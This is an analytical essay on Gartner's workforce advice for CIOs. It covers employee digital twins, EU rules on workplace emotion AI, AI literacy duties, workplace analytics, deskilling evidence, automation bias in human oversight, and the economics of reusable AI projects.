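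An avatar represents an employee to other people through a face, a voice or written messages. A digital twin is a model of how the employee works. The distinction is loose, and Gartner used both terms in January 2026 when it said developers were already replicating high-performing employees and even chief executives. Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, described a related idea in recruitment. Recruiters spend first interviews checking facts on résumés. The chief executive of the software company Eightfold AI wants to change this, and an AI twin might attend in the candidate's place.

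Employees at a video-game media company in Shandong, China, found themselves exchanging messages with an AI model that introduced itself as a former colleague's digital avatar and invited questions at any time, according to Diario del Pueblo's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026), an article on the Spanish-language site of China's People's Daily. The avatar also works as a twin if it answers from what the former colleague knew.

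A twin may not be a faithful copy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared the answers of AI models imitating particular people with those people's own answers and found five systematic distortions. The study used survey questions rather than work decisions, but it gives companies a reason to test a twin against the employee it copies before relying on it. When that employee leaves, the company loses the person best able to spot the twin's mistakes.

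### Whether a twin replaces the employee, and who gets paid

A twin can amplify an employee or replace them, depending on who controls it and whether the employee keeps their job. A support specialist might let a twin answer colleagues' routine questions to free up time for difficult complaints. The company gets more from the specialist and still needs them for new problems. If the company lays off the specialist and keeps the twin, the software has taken over at least part of their work.

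The employee cannot tell in advance which will happen, because the same training data serves both purposes. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power applies here, because a company that can get a specialist's knowledge from a machine has less reason to pay the specialist for it. Specialists who expect this may hold back what they know, which will make the twin worse. A company that wants a good twin therefore has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to agree on terms first.

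Gartner expects employees to demand payment for training their twins and for the use of their likeness long after they leave. It says the best organizations will "protect and reward" that likeness, but doesn't say how much they should pay or for how long.

Employers can reasonably argue that they have already paid for the documents and procedures an employee produced. A company does not usually pay former employees whenever someone reads a manual they wrote, and much of what they knew came from colleagues and company training. The argument is much weaker for an employee's name, face, voice and manner, which the employee did not produce for the company.

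A fair contract would require the employee's consent, payment for time spent training the twin, and a fee for as long as the company uses the employee's identity. A company that did not want to pay the fee could remove the name and voice and keep the documents in a searchable system. If employees found that system just as useful, the company would not need the likeness.

### Emotion AI and the law

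Emotion AI estimates what people feel from signals such as facial expressions, tone of voice or words. Gartner recommends it in the release but doesn't mention that the European Union bans many uses of it on employees.

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The ban covers both selling such systems for this purpose and using them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, lawmakers were concerned about the technology's limited reliability and scientific basis, and about employers' power over employees.

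The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioral characteristics such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines extend "workplace" to virtual workplaces and hiring, so software that judges job candidates' enthusiasm from their faces is probably illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary feature, such as software that mainly transcribes meetings.

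The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing fraud or protecting property. Employers cannot use the medical exception to monitor employees' general well-being, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain illegal. The ban does not cover systems that detect fatigue in pilots or drivers, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

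The ban also does not cover written text or customers' emotions. According to the law firm CMS, a call center may use voice recognition to track how its customers feel, but the Commission says employers must make sure that such systems do not also track employees. The support team's employer could analyze the emotions in employees' typed messages without breaking the ban, even though it has the same power over them. Data protection law would still apply.

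EU data protection law had already restricted emotion AI before the ban. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken that law by using AI to analyze emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the law firm Cooley says the amendment took effect on July 27. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to another law firm, Paul Weiss. These systems include emotion recognition that is not already banned, but the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace was not postponed. The amendment also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says these new bans apply from December 2, 2026.

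Companies that violate the workplace ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But enforcement is fragmented, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first article in the same series. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing.

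The legal risk extends beyond Europe. In October, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reported that technology for predicting employees' moods faced a statewide ban. A CIO who bought emotion AI for employees in California might have to remove it.

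## Shift 2: a workforce that adapts to AI

Gartner says the pace of technological change is exposing gaps in employees' skills and adaptability. It wants employees who keep learning, work across disciplines and thrive in "increasingly fluid roles". It tells companies to invest in AI literacy, AI-enabled skills management, digital dexterity and workstyle analytics, and to make sure their executives are "AI savvy".

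### Adopting and adapting

In its heading, Gartner calls for a workforce that "Adapts (Not Just Adopts)", but it does not define either word in the release. The natural reading is that employees adopt AI when they use it for their existing work, and adapt when they change that work because of what AI can do.

Suppose an analyst spends six hours a week writing a report on customer complaints. If the company only adopts AI, the analyst finishes in two hours, but managers still get the same report every Friday and may learn of a problem a week after it starts. Another company adapts its work to AI. Its reporting team asks managers how they use the report and learns that they mostly look for sudden increases in complaints. The team then has AI check complaints every day and alert managers to anything unusual, while the analyst works with product designers to find the causes. The analyst now has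 to judge whether an alert is real and know the product well enough to investigate.

Adapting takes more work and can go wrong. Somebody has to set up and test the alerts, and managers miss whatever they used to notice by reading a full report. The redesign is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting sooner outweighs these drawbacks.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 1,973 managers and found that business units that redesigned their work were twice as likely to exceed revenue goals as those that just deployed AI and encouraged people to use it. But the successful units may already have been doing well before they redesigned their work, and Gartner's survey of 350 executives has the same limitation.

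An experiment gives better evidence that companies overlook ways to use AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 fast-growing startups and told some of them how other firms had reorganized production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others. But startups have few long-established processes to change, so a large company might find the same information harder to act on.

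It is hard to count the companies that have adapted. In its advice on managing change, Gartner said that just over half of organizations had redesigned or redefined roles because of AI in the past year, but Torres reported that only 4% of technology executives planned to redesign roles for work with AI agents. The two figures come from different questions, and a company could "redefine" a role just by rewriting its job description.

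Companies more often measure AI adoption. Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries and warned that most leaders were mistaking access to AI, or basic use of it, for transformation. Employees who were proficient with AI in several kinds of task were 3.2 times more likely to drive effective process improvements. But 73% of the highly productive users were managers or executives, who usually have more freedom to change how they work. Other employees can start using a chatbot on their own but often need a manager's permission to change a process, such as replacing a weekly report.

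### Defining and measuring the capabilities

Gartner's *Why You Need to Build AI Literacy Now* describes AI literacy as the ability to use AI effectively and responsibly in business and society. It divides the subject into foundations, value, engineering and governance, and varies how much people need to know about each by role. Finance leaders, for example, need to understand AI's value well but its engineering only a little.

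Gartner's *Fix AI Literacy to Unlock ROI* instead calls literacy "a result of employee skills, trust and real-world use". This definition makes it hard to test Gartner's claim that literacy leads to better returns, because employees who already use AI successfully would count as literate by definition. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) offers a narrower concept that is easier to measure, "AI interaction competence", which it defines as a set of practical skills that includes writing precise prompts and checking AI's answers for accuracy, bias and relevance. A company could test how well employees check answers as Wiles and colleagues did, by counting how many deliberate errors they catch.

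The idea of digital dexterity predates Gartner's four shifts. Gartner (2018) applied the term to organizations whose employees could use technology in "unique and highly innovative ways". TechRepublic's *Digital dexterity* quotes a later definition from Gartner's Craig Roth, "the ability and ambition to use technology for better business outcomes", and calls it "a bit fuzzy". In a presentation on digital skills, Gartner (2025) asked people to rate themselves from 1 to 4 on things such as whether they adopt new technology early and have the skills to use it in their jobs.

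Such ratings are easy to collect, but people may not know what they lack. The question about early adoption also fits badly with Shift 2, because someone who waits until a tool is proven and then redesigns a whole process around it would get a poor rating for ambition. Giving people an unfamiliar tool and a realistic task would be a better test.

Gartner does not define AI-enabled skills management in the release. The name suggests software that works out what employees can do, perhaps from their résumés and project records, and recommends training or a new role. Gartner's *How CIOs Can Build the Human-AI Workforce* tells CIOs to identify "portable capabilities" that employees can take from one job to another, and such software could help with this. Records alone might favor employees who describe their skills well over those who have them, so a company could also check samples of people's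 work and follow how they perform after a move.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 456 CEOs and other senior executives and found that CEOs considered only 44% of their CIOs "AI-savvy." But a CEO who knows little about AI might mistake confidence for knowledge. Executives may also underestimate what they need to learn. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 402 senior marketing leaders, 65% expected AI to change the chief marketing officer's role dramatically within two years, but only 32% thought the role needed significantly different skills. Comparing the results executives promised from AI projects with the results delivered would take longer than a survey, but it would test their judgment directly.

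### How long AI skills last

In June 2026, Jan Bansch, an analyst in Gartner's human resources practice, said that the life cycles of AI skills were shortening "to as little as two to five years". Gartner (2026) did not say how it measured a skill's life or how long AI skills used to last. Bansch was discussing the cost of AI talent in roles that pay up to three or four times the average worker's pay, so the figure probably applies better to specialists who build AI systems than to support workers who check an AI's drafts.

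Training returns less when the skills it teaches lose their value quickly. Suppose a course costs $1,500 per employee, including time away from work, and initially raises the value of the employee's work by $1,000 a year. If that benefit shrinks steadily to nothing over five years, it totals $2,500 and the company comes out $1,000 ahead. If it shrinks to nothing over two years, it totals only $1,000 and the company loses $500. The company breaks even if the benefit lasts three years and the employee stays that long.

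Companies can respond by choosing training more carefully rather than stopping it. They can keep courses short and hold them just before people need the skill. Gartner recommends that formal training make up only 10% of an AI literacy program, with 20% coming from colleagues and 70% from experience on the job. Companies can also concentrate on knowledge that lasts. Tricks for getting good answers from a particular model may soon be useless, but employees will need to know how to check a refund against company policy for as long as the company gives refunds.

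Skills' short life cycles also weaken the case for hiring expensive specialists instead of training existing staff, because the specialists' skills go out of date too, while their salaries continue. Some skills lose value because the tools become easier to use. An employee who learned to write elaborate prompts then loses an advantage, but the company has little need to replace that skill.

### Does AI training improve performance?

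Most experiments on AI at work measure the effect of the tool rather than the effect of training workers. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), randomized trials typically compare people who have generative AI with people who don't. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give everyone the same AI and train only some of them.

Trials that give workers access to AI can still show who might need help. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in customer service at Alibaba. Access to an AI assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but it disrupted the work of some top performers. The study recommends giving those employees feedback so that they can correct the problem. A single course for the whole support team would probably not address their problem.

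The startup experiment is closer to a test of training, because the researchers gave firms knowledge instead of a tool. The results support teaching managers where AI could change their business, but the experiment did not test courses for ordinary employees.

In July 2025, Gartner surveyed 3,029 employees and classified only 3% as "AI superstars", who consistently get value from AI. It said the share rises to 15% with guidance. But guidance may not explain all of that increase, because Gartner's definition of a superstar includes a person's mindset and how often they use AI, and the keenest employees may be the ones who seek guidance.

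Gartner sensibly tells companies to judge training by business results rather than completion rates. But results can also improve for other reasons, such as a better AI model arriving in the same month as the course. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* has a design that companies could copy, with a test beforehand, a randomized training program lasting a few days, a measured task at the end, and a record of who drops out. An employer with 100 support workers could train a randomly chosen 50 first, compare both groups' speed and errors for a month, and then decide whether to train the rest.

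### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems or use them for work in the European Union to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, and among contractors and others who use AI on their behalf. This requirement applies whether or not AI literacy makes the companies more productive.

Before the July 2026 amendment to the Act, the duty was stricter, and companies had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy. Article 4 now states that companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Commission had proposed dropping companies' direct obligation altogether, but the European Parliament rejected this, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

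Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains what this means in practice in *AI literacy*. A company should take account of what its staff already know and the risks of the particular systems they use. A support team with an AI refund assistant would need to learn what mistakes the assistant makes and whom they could hurt, so a general video about AI would probably not be enough. The regulator also recommends keeping records, but says a company does not need a standard course, an outside certificate or an AI officer.

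Authorities could begin enforcing the duty on August 2, 2026, according to Data Protection Report, but the penalties are less clear. Cabral (2025) argued before the amendment that the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4. Commission guidance from July 27, 2026, quoted by 9am.works, says that national authorities "could impose penalties". Cabral and the Commission can both be right if the penalties come from national law. Enforcement is more likely when an incident results from a lack of training, 9am.works reports. The Bundesnetzagentur says that poor AI literacy may count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm.

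### Workstyle analytics and surveillance

Gartner said in 2023 that workstyle analytics "derives insights from employees' digital footprints and data" (quoted by ActivTrak, 2023, which sells such software). These footprints could include the programs people open and the time they spend in meetings. The software might help a company see whether a team has adapted to AI, for example by showing that analysts now spend less time copying figures and more time with product designers. But it measures activity better than value. Two hours in a spreadsheet could be wasted or very useful, so a company should check whether the patterns in the data predict results it cares about, such as fewer errors.

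Critics could object that workstyle analytics is surveillance under a friendlier name. Gartner's own categories overlap. It says productivity monitoring tools are among the products that provide workstyle analytics, and in 2023 it listed ActivTrak under both workstyle analytics and "employee productivity monitoring". It gave workstyle analytics the higher benefit rating of the two.

Monitoring could also defeat the purpose of Shift 2. Employees who fear that the data will decide who loses their job may avoid experiments that make them look idle, or open the AI tool just to raise their usage figures. Gartner says that anxiety about job losses slows AI adoption, and that nearly 90% of employees are willing to change how they work if they trust how the company manages the change.

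Gartner would presumably reply that the purpose is different. Its definition refers to "the constraints of responsible data use", and the benefits it lists include finding software that slows people down and warning employees about burnout. A company could let employees see their own data, show managers only team averages, and rule out using the data for appraisals or layoffs. These limits would answer much of the objection if the company put them in a binding agreement with its employees, although averages give little protection in a team of three. Without such an agreement, a new manager facing a budget cut could drop the limits.

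In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to state their purpose and to collect only the data they need for it. An employer that gathers data to fix slow software therefore cannot freely reuse it to choose whom to lay off.

The AI Act also classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behavior as high-risk, so the rules for it are among those postponed to December 2, 2027. According to Cuatrecasas, suppliers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before that date without meeting the new requirements, until they significantly change its design. Monitoring software that a CIO buys in 2026 may therefore never have to meet those requirements.

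## Shift 3: keeping context, judgment and meaning

Gartner warns that companies could lose context, human judgment and institutional knowledge as they build AI into more of their processes. It advises them to design systems that improve decisions, to keep people overseeing the AI, and to make sure workers know why a process runs as it does.

Gartner does not define these terms in the release. In ordinary use, context means the circumstances of a particular case, such as a supplier's history of billing mistakes. Judgment is the ability to decide well when the rules do not settle what to do. Institutional knowledge covers how and why people do their work, and "meaning" in Gartner's heading probably refers to the why.

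Companies write some of this knowledge down. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) distinguishes "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures, from "tacit" knowledge, which they acquire through practice, mentorship and repeated exposure to real situations. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people cannot fully put tacit knowledge into words.

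But plenty of unwritten knowledge is not tacit. For example, people may never have written down the reason for a rule, even though one sentence would be enough. A company can keep that kind of knowledge by asking people and writing down their answers, but it can keep tacit knowledge only if people go on doing the work and teaching others.

### An invoice that matches

Suppose a company orders 100 pumps at $120 each and the supplier sends an invoice for $12,000. Accounting software compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, finds 100 pumps on all three, and approves the payment.

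An experienced clerk would have held the invoice because she knows that this supplier sometimes sends too few pumps, and that the warehouse copies the quantity from the supplier's delivery note without opening the boxes. If she had asked the warehouse to count the pumps, she would have learned that only 90 had arrived. The company has overpaid by $1,200, and if this happens every month it will lose $14,400 a year.

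The written procedure might even include her check, as an instruction to call the warehouse before paying this supplier. But if nobody knows the reason for it, a manager trying to speed up payments will see only a step that delays one supplier's invoices, and may remove it. People also won't think to apply the check to a new supplier with the same habit, or know that they can safely drop it once the warehouse starts counting deliveries.

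One sentence in the procedure would preserve the reason, but not the clerk's ability to notice when some other invoice looks odd, which she developed by handling thousands of ordinary ones.

### An accounting firm that forgot how to do its work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case at an accounting firm, called AccComp in the paper. In 2008 the firm began using software to calculate depreciation on its clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery, for both their accounts and their taxes. The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency.

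In 2015 managers replaced the software to simplify the firm's computer systems, without realizing how much the accountants depended on it. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. The accountants had not made an adjustment that the old software made automatically, and some had not known it was needed. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier.

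AccComp had lost knowledge in several ways. Experienced accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand. Two colleagues who joined at about the time the software arrived had never learned its finer points, although they were legally responsible for clients' records. The one accountant the firm had relied on to keep up with the rules and train the others left soon after the switch. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants had rarely looked at the explanations.

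The study covers one firm, and the researchers reconstructed events mainly from interviews with 16 people. The software followed fixed rules, unlike generative AI. The firm had no visible trouble during the seven years it used the software, so the lost knowledge became a problem only when the firm stopped using it.

### When experts leave

Headcount at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal government's workforce, fell by 1,052, or 35%, between December 2024 and March 2026, MeriTalk reports. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of service. It concluded that the cuts had reduced institutional knowledge and OPM's capacity to do its work. OPM also lost 41% of its staff under 30, some of whom might have replaced the experienced staff who left.

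The Trump administration ordered these cuts, and AI did not cause them. Years of service are also only a rough measure of what people know. The case shows how quickly an organization can lose experienced staff, but it is weak evidence about layoffs that follow AI adoption.

So far, there is little evidence that AI is pushing experts out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied US payroll records and found an employment shortfall among young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, but no comparable shortfall among experienced workers. Employment of experienced workers even rose in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. But a company can still lay off the only clerk who understands a supplier, and national payroll data would not show it.

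### When the remaining staff lose practice

The best-known evidence of lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

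The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for every difference between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. He told Science Media Centre UK that the doctors may have found less because they were busier, in comments republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025).

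A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

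| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly from before AI to after it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the three who had found growths least often before the AI performed few of the later colonoscopies, which raised the group's average. Almost none of the rise remained once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

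The Norwegian trial is somewhat stronger evidence because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors for longer. For experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a growth. A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but the trial does not rule out a smaller one.

Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on some days, so they may have searched less carefully on days without it, without losing any skill. The Norwegian doctors, however, knew that the AI was gone.

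Even brief help from AI can affect how people work afterward. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant that would give answers if asked. After losing the assistant, these people did worse and were less persistent than those who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments like this do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

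### When newcomers never learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people need to check an AI's code.

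The developers with AI did not finish significantly sooner, so on average they learned less without saving much time. But how they used it seemed to matter. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were more curious.

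Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the experiment is about learning something new at any level of experience. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which do not require them to think through a series of questions.

AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy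 training* (2025), a study of only six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, found that those who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it.

Newcomers can't learn on the job, with or without AI, if companies don't hire them. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations ended with 89 and the others with 110, a gap of about 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

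The cause of the gap is uncertain. Google economists blamed interest rates and others blamed overhiring by technology companies, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends predate the wide use of generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. AI plausibly explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

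*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* uses an economic model to explain why a shortage of entry-level work could do lasting damage. Novices learn tacit skills by working beside experts, who teach them in exchange for their labor. Novices cannot easily borrow money to pay an expert instead, because nobody can verify what the expert will teach them. If AI does the novices' share of the work more cheaply, experts have less reason to take them on. In the invoice example, a junior clerk used to process hundreds of routine invoices and bring the odd ones to the experienced clerk. Once software handles the routine ones, the company has little work for a junior, so nobody learns to replace the experienced clerk.

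In May 2026, Gartner (2026) warned that AI was leaving junior employees fewer chances to build judgment. Kaelyn Lowmaster, an analyst in its human resources practice, added that people with AI can now meet their targets "without developing the depth of expertise required for more complex roles". A company that promotes people on their results could promote someone who cannot do the next job. Gartner again recommends simulations, along with guided practice. Both could teach a junior clerk about known billing problems, but a simulation cannot include a problem that nobody knows about yet.

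### Why people approve an AI's mistakes

Gartner recommends human oversight, which can take several forms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches for exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews overall results. A clerk in the loop would approve every invoice, while one over the loop might see only the monthly total of disputed payments.

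Having a person approve every decision fails as a safeguard if the person simply agrees with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this tendency, called automation bias, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People may miss signs of an error or assume that the system is more likely to be right than they are.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise gave some protection, so a company that stops developing experts also weakens its oversight of AI.

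Better AI can make oversight harder. If the software handles 990 of every 1,000 invoices correctly, a clerk who approves everything will almost always be right and will have little reason to look closely, so the ten mistakes will go through. People also overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and the pump invoice would carry no flag.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to make their own decision before seeing its answer. Explanations from the AI reduce overreliance when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can otherwise increase it. For example, the explanation "The invoice matches the delivery record" sounds like a good reason to pay, but it would mislead a clerk who did not know how the warehouse fills in its records. That clerk would find a count of the boxes much more useful.

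Feedback may help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to AI assistants when they received "metacognitive" feedback, which is about how they are thinking rather than whether their answer is right.

Deciding first takes time the AI was supposed to save, so a company might require it only for a sample. If clerks judged 50 of the 1,000 invoices themselves each month, at six minutes each, the work would take five hours and keep them in practice. But with ten mistakes in every 1,000 invoices, a random 50 would contain at least one mistake in only about two months out of five. To learn whether its clerks catch mistakes, the company would have to add invoices it knows are wrong.

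### Gartner's three technologies

Gartner suggests that CIOs consider decision intelligence platforms, conversational user interfaces and generative UI for Shift 3.

A decision intelligence platform is software for designing and managing decisions. According to Gartner's *Decision Intelligence Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, it must let people model a decision, carry it out and monitor it. For invoices, the model would set out what the software checks, when it pays and when it sends the invoice to a person. The company could also record the reason for each rule and track which payments later led to disputes. Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson told SD Times that platforms can reveal flaws and biases in past decisions, but managers may resist software that evaluates their own decisions.

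Such a platform addresses the part of the risk that comes from unrecorded reasons. If people enter those reasons, a manager who wants to remove the warehouse check will see why it exists. But the platform cannot record what nobody thinks to mention. Companies can also use the same software to automate the decision, which gives clerks less practice. SD Times reported Gartner's prediction that by 2030 people would trust explicitly modeled decisions five times as much as ungoverned ones. That added trust would have a drawback if it led clerks to check less.

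Conversational user interfaces let people ask for information in ordinary language, by typing or speaking. A new clerk could ask why the company calls the warehouse about one supplier and get an answer in seconds, if the reason is on record. If it isn't, the AI might give a plausible but wrong reason. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research on office work in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. The interfaces also depend on employees asking questions, which AccComp's accountants seldom did.

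With generative UI, an AI model creates the screen as well as the content, so it might produce a chart or an interactive form instead of a page of text. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative UI* that people overwhelmingly preferred such screens to the usual text when generation time was ignored. But people may prefer these screens without understanding more or making better decisions. The technology could still support oversight if it made checking easier, for example by showing an invoice beside a photograph of the delivery and the supplier's past disputes.

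None of the three gives a junior clerk experience or keeps an expert in the company. A CIO who bought all of them would still need to decide who practices the work and how often.

### Whether AI can preserve what people know

AI might also protect institutional knowledge. An experienced clerk can leave or forget, and can talk to only a few colleagues at a time. An AI system with access to ten years of emails might find the original dispute over missing pumps, which a new clerk wouldn't know to look for, and could share it with every clerk in the company.

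The best evidence for this view is that AI-suggested replies helped less skilled customer-support workers most, as we would expect if the AI were passing on what the best workers do. But those workers may not have learned to solve problems without it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training did better data science with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access to it.

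An exoskeleton may be all the company needs. People reasonably let some skills go when technology makes them obsolete, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give cursive writing as an example. The case for keeping a skill is strongest when employees remain responsible for the result, or when the company would have to do the work itself if the system failed. AccComp's accountants met both conditions. If a company can wait a day for its invoice software to be restored, it may not need clerks who can process every invoice by hand, but it still needs someone who can tell when the software is paying for goods that never arrived.

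AccComp did recover its knowledge, which suggests that such losses need not be permanent. The accountants studied the old software's manual and tax rules, and took apart its spreadsheets to see how the software had calculated its figures. Managers made training compulsory and held workshops where staff solved example cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They also wrote manuals for their successors. The firm then tried to automate the repetitive parts of the work again, but expected its accountants to understand all of it.

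## Shift 4: making each use of AI cheaper than the last

When AccComp returned to automation, its accountants had manuals and training to draw on. Gartner's fourth shift applies a similar idea to a company's series of AI projects. Gartner says long-term success depends on going beyond everyday AI tools and creating conditions in which each use case (a job a company gives to AI) is "faster, less expensive and safer than the one before it." Gartner calls the result "compound value" in the shift's heading but doesn't explain in the release how a company would achieve it.

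### Where the savings could come from

Suppose an insurer first uses AI to sort incoming claims. It has to clean up its claims records, connect them to the AI, test the system's security, decide who may see what, and teach staff to check the results. A second project that drafts letters to claimants can use the same records and connections. The security team already has a list of tests, and the people who ran the first project know what tends to go wrong.

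Reusable software can help too. Gartner (2025) recommends building systems from specialized AI agents that a company can reuse in other workflows, and says this approach speeds up delivery and reduces risk. In its May 2026 advice on AI talent, Gartner suggested a central repository of use cases so that teams can learn from each other and avoid duplicating work.

Building for reuse costs more at first. A claims team might connect its own system to a database in a week, but other departments can use that connection only if somebody documents it, sets rules for access and maintains it.

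### Ten projects

Suppose the insurer's first project costs $1 million and each later one costs 20% less than the one before. A rival that starts from scratch each time pays $1 million for every project. After ten projects, the rival has spent $10 million and the insurer has spent $4.46 million.

That assumption is too optimistic. At that rate the insurer's twentieth project would cost about $14,000, and it could run any number of projects for less than $5 million in total. In practice, each new project still requires people to study how a department operates, redesign its work and train its staff. The last column of the table assumes that this work costs $400,000 per project and that only the other $600,000 falls by 20% each time.

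| Project | Company starts afresh | All costs fall by 20% | Only shared costs fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Second | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $880,000 |
| Fifth | $1,000,000 | $410,000 | $646,000 |
| Tenth | $1,000,000 | $134,000 | $481,000 |
| **All ten** | **$10,000,000** | **$4,463,000** | **$6,678,000** |

Even on the more cautious assumption, the insurer saves a third of the cost. If it spent an extra $300,000 on the first project to make the parts reusable, it would recover that money by the third project. A company that wanted only two projects would do better to build each one from scratch.

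Costs fall by less with each project, so falling costs alone don't compound like interest. In the last column, the second project costs $120,000 less than the first, but the tenth costs only about $20,000 less than the ninth. The value compounds only if the company spends the savings on more projects. With $10 million, the insurer could run 17 projects while its rival ran ten, provided it had 17 worth running.

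### What would stop the decline

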